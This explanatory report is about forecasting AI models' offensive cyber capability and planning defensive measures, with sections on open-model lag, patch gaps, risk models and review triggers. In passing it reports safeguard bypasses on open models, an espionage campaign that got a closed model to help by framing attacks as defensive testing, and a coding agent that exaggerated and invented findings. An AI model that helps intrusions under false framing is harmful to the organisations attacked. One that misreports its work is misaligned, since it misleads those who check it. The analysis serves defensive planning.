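These estimates differ partly because open models are weaker at some skills than others. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. On an average of 20 flaws, the best closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. An index built mainly from exploit tests should therefore show a longer lag than AISI's broader set of tasks.

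It is also unclear whether open models are further behind on cyber tasks than on other work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months for general capability, which is shorter than the lag for cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind on cyber tasks, where it matched a model from February 2026, than it was overall, where it matched one from December 2025.

#### What the lag does to the trend

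If the lag stays the same, open models improve as fast as closed ones but reach each level later. With AISI's cyber doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models' horizons are 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models' horizons.

If the lag shrinks, open models are improving faster than closed ones. Using the midpoints of AISI's ranges, the lag fell from about 8 months to 5.5 over roughly a year. In those 12 months, open models made as much progress as closed models had made in 14.5. If closed models had a doubling time of 4.7 months, open models would have had one of about 3.9. This estimate is rough because both ranges are wide, and in December AISI said that the gap had since stayed broadly the same. But a forecast based only on closed models would miss this kind of change.

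If open models follow closed models at a stable lag, any sudden jump in closed models will also appear in open models after that lag. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models had made in April. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Barry's estimate suggests that this was slightly early, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. By November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, open models had reached the level of June's closed models, at least for attacks on simulated networks.

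#### Safeguards and running costs

Safeguards do little to lengthen the lag. Anyone with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI barely needed to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused only occasionally and usually complied after a few more tries. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI's experience with other open models was similar.

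A developer can also remove a skill before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. AISI's new ranges did not test exploit writing separately, so the model's success on them doesn't show whether the reduction worked. Someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in.

Running costs limit attackers, but only weakly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But attackers can rent access. In AISI's July tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Faisal reports that each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each break-in would cost about $140 at a success rate of 3 in 10, and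 $420 at 1 in 10.

Attackers also don't have to wait for open-weight models. In the best-documented AI-run espionage campaign, the attackers used a closed model and got it to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore doesn't guarantee a period of safety, though developers can detect and stop some misuse of closed models.

### From capability to harm

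A more capable attacker does more harm only if defenders don't improve as much. Defenders have the same models, and sometimes get them first. Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that money may explain part of the rise, since Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

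#### The patch gap

Finding a flaw protects people only after they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this danger on the Firefox browser. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

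The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. On the most recent versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000 in total. The team spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and failed, so the same model can succeed against one browser and fail against another.

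Because of the patch gap, harm depends on how fast attackers are relative to defenders. Suppose that users receive a fix seven days after it becomes public. An attacker who needs ten days to build an exploit gains nothing. One who needs five days has two days to use it, and one who needs two and a half days has four and a half. Halving the time from ten days to five makes an attack possible, while further halvings add less and less time to use the exploit. If the developer cut the gap to two days, all three attackers would be too late.

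Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, and others disagree. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders, since a software company can deploy a fix quickly but a hospital may depend on equipment that it can't easily update.

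#### What incidents show so far

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows how large the gap between attempts and harm can be. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

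Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns observed up to August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and default passwords. Exploiting these takes an expert little time, so such attacks don't require a longer time horizon. AI mainly lets attackers target more victims at once.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These bans show that misuse is common, but a single year's total gives no growth rate. The number of bans also depends on how well the company detects misuse. Nobody can keep such a record for open models running on private machines, so known incidents may become less representative as attackers switch to these models.

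#### Turning a horizon into expected losses

A simple risk model breaks the expected yearly loss into three factors:

expected loss = N × p × L,

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p is the chance that each succeeds and L is the average loss from a success. The time horizon directly affects only p. With METR's success curve, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 2^β. If β is 0.6, p can rise by at most a factor of about 1.5. Unless β is greater than 1, doubling the horizon can't more than double p.

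The table applies this to a hypothetical attack that would take an expert 40 hours, with β = 0.6 and 1,000 possible victims. In the third column, criminals attack all 1,000 regardless of their chance of success. In the last column, each attempt costs them $2,500, mostly for human work, and a success earns them $10,000, so they attack only if the chance of success is above 25%.

| 50% horizon | Chance of success | Successful attacks, attempts fixed | Successful attacks, only if profitable |
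|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 22% | 220 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| 20 hours | 40% | 400 | 400 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 80 hours | 60% | 600 | 600 |

If the number of attempts is fixed, a sixteenfold rise in the horizon less than triples the number of successful attacks. If criminals need to make a profit, the first doubling raises the number from zero to 300, and later doublings have much smaller effects. Real criminals have different costs, so the total would rise less abruptly. But a fall in a cost they share, such as the price of running a model, could make attacks profitable for many of them at once.

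The other factors can also change independently of the horizon. Better backups reduce L, faster patching reduces p, and arrests or a lack of interest in the victim reduce N. A spy may spend far more attacking one ministry than a criminal would attacking a thousand shops. The model also treats attacks as separate events, so it understates the danger from a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use.

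Technical thresholds can produce jumps too. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the browser test, but it scored 32% because the test gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. Those partial successes are useless to an attacker who needs full control. In one attempt on Firefox, GLM-5.3 could already read and change the browser's memory, but other protections kept it from the victim's files. It needed several more stages to get past them and produce an attack that could work on anyone who opened the page. A doubling of the time horizon may therefore add little to cyber risk, or it may make a new kind of attack work.

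## Setting and revising a planning horizon

A planner can use a fitted doubling time to work out a range of dates by which AI might reach a stated capability, and how soon the plan will need review. Both should influence the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a plan fixes decisions before anyone reviews them. AISI warns that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it is not a forecast. Any date calculated from a doubling time therefore depends on that rate continuing.

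### From a threshold to a range of dates

The planner first has to express the worrying capability as a time horizon. If the best models now have a horizon of H hours and the threshold is T hours, then

months until attackers have the capability = D × log₂(T/H) + lag,

where D is the doubling time in months and the lag is the delay before the attackers in question can use such a model.

Suppose the best models have a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and the planner is worried about an attack that would take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks. The threshold is 40 times the current horizon, so the horizon has to double 5.3 times (log₂ 40). The table gives the dates, before any lag, for METR's latest doubling time for software tasks (3.6 months) and AISI's two for cyber tasks (4.7 and 8 months).

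| Threshold | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.7 months | D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 19 months | 25 months | 43 months |
| 1,600 hours | 31 months | 41 months | 69 months |

A threshold ten times higher adds 3.3 doublings, or 12, 16 and 27 months at the three rates. It is easy to misjudge the threshold by that much. With the slope of β = 0.6 used earlier, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at 160-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 1,600 hours. A planner who starts to worry at an 80% success rate on these tasks therefore has a threshold ten times higher than one who starts to worry at 50%.

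Some attackers, such as a criminal content with a 10% success rate, can accept much lower reliability. For that criminal, the same curve puts the threshold at a 50% horizon of about 4 hours, which is the current horizon in this example, so the threshold has already been reached. The curve may not hold at such low success rates, but the planner should decide which attacker the date refers to before debating the doubling time.

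The lag also depends on the attacker. For those who rely on freely downloadable models, AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months moves the range for the 160-hour threshold from 19–43 months to 23–50. Attackers who buy access to models from illegal resellers hardly have to wait. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of attacks partly to these resellers.

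The planner counts the months from the release of the model whose horizon they use. If that model came out five months before the plan was written, five months have already passed.

### Which error matters most

An error in the doubling time moves the projected date further with each doubling needed to reach the threshold, but an error in the threshold or the current horizon moves it by the same amount however far away the threshold is. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.7 months and changes one assumption at a time, for thresholds that appear to be one and four years away.

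| Changed assumption | Date for the one-year threshold | Date for the four-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 9 months | 37 months |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 20 months | 82 months |
| Threshold is ten times higher | 28 months | 64 months |
| Current horizon is 2.3 times longer | 6 months | 42 months |
| Current horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 18 months | 54 months |
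| Attackers wait 7 months for an open model | 19 months | 55 months |

When the threshold is forecast to be one year away, a mistake about the threshold matters most. An error of 2.3 times in the current horizon, the figure ErnestScribbler gave for differences between the people timed, matters about as much as the doubling time. When the threshold is forecast to be four years away, the doubling time matters most, and the fastest and slowest rates give dates almost four years apart. The slower rate causes more delay than the higher threshold once the forecast date is more than about 22 months away.

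A planner working on next year's budget should therefore put most effort into describing the attack and finding out what current models can do. Better statistics on the trend would help more with a four-year plan, but they can't show whether the rate will change, so planners should not base an expensive decision solely on a date projected four years ahead.

#### When the current horizon is unknown

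A saturated test gives only a lower limit for H. The table shows how this affects the date for the 160-hour threshold if the lower limit is 4 hours.

| True current horizon | Months to 160 hours, D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 25 |
| 16 hours | 16 |
| 40 hours | 9 |
| 160 hours or more | 0 |

The lower limit on the horizon still gives a latest date for each rate. At the slowest of the three rates, models would reach the threshold within 43 months, even if the true horizon is only 4 hours. The true horizon could also be long enough that models have already reached the threshold, unless other evidence rules that out.

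A direct test can provide that evidence. If the best models repeatedly fail on a simulated network like the planner's own, they probably have not reached the threshold. If they succeed, the planner no longer needs the formula. The planner also needs to know how recent the test is, because a failure in July is weak evidence about models released in November.

### Comparing dates with lead times

A measure protects an organisation only once it is finished, so the latest safe time to start is the threat date minus the lead time. The next table applies this to the earliest and latest threat dates for attackers using open models, 23 and 50 months. The lead times are assumptions for a medium-sized organisation, and real ones vary widely.

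| Measure | Assumed lead time | Latest start, threat in month 23 | Latest start, threat in month 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up faster patching | 3 months | Month 20 | Month 47 |
| Train staff | 9 months | Month 14 | Month 41 |
| Buy and install equipment | 12 months | Month 11 | Month 38 |
| Replace an old system | 36 months | 13 months ago | Month 14 |
| Change encryption throughout | 60 months | 37 months ago | 10 months ago |

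Installing one fix may take minutes, but an organisation that wants to install every urgent fix within hours first needs a list of its systems, a quick way to test fixes, and someone on duty at weekends. The lead time in the first row is the time this preparation takes.

Old systems are the hardest to plan for. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Even the end of 2028 is only about 25 months away, so a three-year replacement programme that starts now would finish about a year late. The operator also needs temporary protection, such as disconnecting the system from the internet.

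AI may shorten some of these lead times, but probably not as fast as it speeds up attacks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that could write a software fix in an hour might still have to check that the fix doesn't disable a scanner.

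### Which decisions can wait

#### Measures worth taking at any rate

Some measures would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the Five Eyes, published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They urged organisations to

- connect fewer systems to the outside world
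- install security fixes faster
- deal with unsupported systems
- restrict who can access critical systems
- rehearse their response to a break-in.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new.

Recent attacks support that advice. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September but had exploited no new weaknesses. Martin also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An organisation that has fixed such weaknesses is safer whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 8 months.

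#### Measures that must start early

A slow measure can't wait for better evidence if the threat might arrive before the organisation could finish. If the next review is R months away, the organisation should start now whenever

lead time > earliest plausible threat date − R.

If the threat date is 23 months away and the plan is reviewed every six months, any work that takes longer than 17 months needs to start now, because only 17 months will remain at the next review. In the table, that includes replacing old systems and changing encryption.

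An organisation can start replacing a system without committing the whole budget. The first stage is often cheap, because it involves listing what depends on the old system, choosing a design and agreeing terms with suppliers. If this stage takes 12 of the 36 months, finishing it cuts the remaining lead time to 24 months, and the organisation can still stop if progress in AI slows.

#### Measures that can wait for a trigger

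Other measures are quick to adopt but expensive, or would soon be out of date. A company might decide in advance to cut off suppliers' remote access, pay for round-the-clock monitoring or buy automated defence tools only if a test produces a specified result. Waiting has some value, since defence tools bought in two years will probably be better than today's. But the company has to prepare beforehand, because a contract that takes nine months to negotiate would delay the response.

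### Changing encryption

The switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, shows how suddenly a long programme can become urgent. Quantum computers could break many of the encryption methods now in use. The switch usually takes years because organisations have to find every place they use the old methods, including in products they bought.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute. But both companies brought forward the end of their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier.

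No doubling time for hacking tasks would have given this date. The weaknesses had always existed, but no one had found them before. The programme was designed to prepare for quantum computers, but advances in AI made it urgent first. A planner who postponed the switch because quantum computers seemed far off would have been late, even though the forecast was reasonable.

Bringing the date forward was possible because the new standards already existed. The two technology companies are also wealthy and can move faster than most organisations, and they have not yet met the date they announced. A hospital or water company has to wait for its suppliers. That wait may now shorten somewhat, because in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster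 switch and said they were working to help others make it.

Replacing encryption also needs an earlier deadline than other measures, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption exists. If data must stay secret for ten years, the organisation has to finish replacing the old encryption ten years before anyone can break it. The latest start date for the replacement is therefore the threat date minus both the lead time and the period of secrecy.

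### The costs of acting early and acting late

Acting too early wastes money that could have reduced other risks, and hurried changes can cause failures, but acting late leaves an organisation exposed. A planner can compare these harms without knowing the exact doubling time.

A hypothetical company needs 24 months to replace a system. It can start now and finish in month 24, or wait a year for better evidence and finish in month 36. Starting now costs $500,000 more than waiting. Once attackers have the relevant capability, each month with the old system costs $200,000 in expected losses. The company assigns a 30% probability to a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40% to 4.7 months and 30% to 8 months, and allows a lag of five months.

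| Doubling time | Probability | Threat date | Months exposed if the company waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 30% | Month 24 | 12 |
| 4.7 months | 40% | Month 30 | 6 |
| 8 months | 30% | Month 48 | 0 |

The average exposure is 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 6 months, so the expected loss is $1.2 million. Starting now avoids that loss, so the company should not wait.

If the true threshold is ten times higher, the answer changes, because the threat dates become months 36, 46 and 74 and waiting a year adds no exposure. If the company isn't sure which threshold is right, it should start now as long as the lower one has a probability above about 42%, because 0.42 × $1.2 million is roughly $500,000. The decision depends more on how hard the company's network is to attack than on a precise estimate of the doubling time.

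Real losses are harder to estimate, and the evidence can look different from one month to the next. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, so someone could reasonably have concluded that the agencies had overreacted. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise, and two quiet months would have been a poor reason to cancel the work. The announcement Martin covered gave no figures, so the size of the rise is unclear.

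Overreaction does the most harm when a measure is hard to reverse, so reversible measures need less evidence. A company that disconnects a little-used service can reconnect it next week, but it may be unable to return to a working system it abandoned for an untested replacement.

### How often to review the plan

A plan goes out of date as the real horizon moves away from the one it assumed. If the plan assumes one doubling time and the true one is shorter, the time until the forecast is a full doubling too low is

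1 / (1/D_true − 1/D_plan).

If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, capability will be twice what the plan forecast after about 15 months if the plan assumes 4.7 months, and after about six and a half if it assumes 8. A planner who used AISI's estimate from November 2025 could therefore have needed a new one by the following summer, even without a sudden jump in capability.

Waiting for statistical proof of a new rate would take too long, because even a doubled rate may take four more models to confirm. A review every six months suits the rates discussed here. The planner need not reopen every decision, but can update the current horizon and the lag, recalculate the range of dates, and check whether any measure has reached its latest start date.

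The Five Eyes agencies warn in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", but they give no fixed interval.

#### The NCSC's assessment to 2027

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, 16 months after its earlier assessment of January 2024. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow more than tenfold between reviews that far apart.

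In the 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so an organisation that treated the judgement as an assurance would have ignored a considerable risk. The NCSC also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely".

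By early November 2026 the NCSC had published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. That month Britain's cyber chief said the country was likely to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). On 1 December AISI announced its Zero Energy results. The same day, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

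KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and says organisations may have to reconsider risks they had accepted. It advises them to fix internet-connected systems within hours instead of days, and to replace or remove any that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

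The December result makes the 2025 claim that skilled people would have to stay involved look much weaker. It does not disprove the claim, because Zero Energy is a simulation with no one defending it and the 2025 judgement was about real attacks. The NCSC's other main expectation, that AI would mostly increase the volume and impact of familiar kinds of attack, has held up better, and matches what the NCSC reported seeing in November 2026. Planners may be able to rely on a judgement about the direction of change for longer than on one about what AI cannot yet do.

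### Triggers

Under a fixed schedule, the next review could have come up to six months after the December result. A plan therefore also needs triggers, which are results that immediately prompt a review or a prepared measure.

#### Setting the level

A trigger has to come early enough for the organisation to finish its response. For a measure with a known lead time, the horizon that should set it off is

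trigger horizon = T / 2^((lead time + reporting delay − lag)/D).

Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, the measure takes 12 months, evaluators publish results two months after a model's release, and attackers wait four months for an open model. The organisation then needs ten months' warning (12 + 2 − 4). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten months is 2.8 doublings, so the trigger should be a horizon of about 23 hours. At a doubling time of 8 months, the trigger could be 67 hours. The lower figure is the cautious choice because progress may be fast.

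Reporting delays of this size are realistic. Irregular published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September, but AISI didn't publish its result for the same model on Zero Energy until December. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, but published about two weeks after the launch, by Constantin's dates.

A trigger of 23 hours would be hard to use at present. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell a model with a 23-hour horizon from one with a 50-hour horizon. Until longer tasks exist, planners have to use results on simulated networks as well.

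#### Choosing a pass mark

Evaluators often give a model about ten attempts at a simulated network. A trigger that requires only one success will go off early, but it will also go off for very unreliable models. The table compares it with a trigger that requires three successes.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
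| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

One success is a good trigger when the measure is cheap or attackers can try many times. An expensive measure may justify waiting for three successes, although this trigger would miss a model with a 30% success rate more than a third of the time.

A single very hard test may give no warning of a jump in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. Both came out in the second half of 2026, and no model had a middling score before the change. Planners could use a series of increasingly difficult networks, or track how many steps of an attack models complete before they fail, though a large jump could still come without warning under either method.

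#### Stating the conditions

OpenAI has a formal trigger of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber security if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said early results for its forthcoming Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out will produce more false alarms than waiting for proof that a model has reached it, but it allows more time to prepare.

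The word "well-protected" can be interpreted in different ways. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. According to Constantin, AISI reported in December that the same model had solved AISI's hardened network, and said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. The two evaluators used different targets, so they can both be right. But under a plan to "act when AI can defeat a hardened target", the September result would have meant waiting and the December result would have meant acting. The trigger should specify the defences, the attacker's starting access, the token budget and the number of successes required.

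Planners should also check that the test measures the skill they are worried about. On Irregular's shorter tasks, the success rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but the score for evasion, or avoiding detection, only rose from 51% to 52%. An organisation that relies on detecting intruders therefore needs a separate trigger for evasion.

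#### What a trigger should set off

Zero Energy is a good reason to review a plan but not to assume that every network is defenceless. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the simulation was easier than a well-run real network. AISI had switched off some of Windows' protection for stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. Other differences could have made the simulation harder, since it had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. AISI also noted that a person guiding the model might have improved its results.

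According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet recognised security standards such as the government-backed Cyber Essentials. It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. How a company should respond to the same result therefore depends on its defences. A company with basic protections and people watching its network at night can bring its next review forward, while one with an unsupported server open to the internet should disconnect it before doing any calculations.
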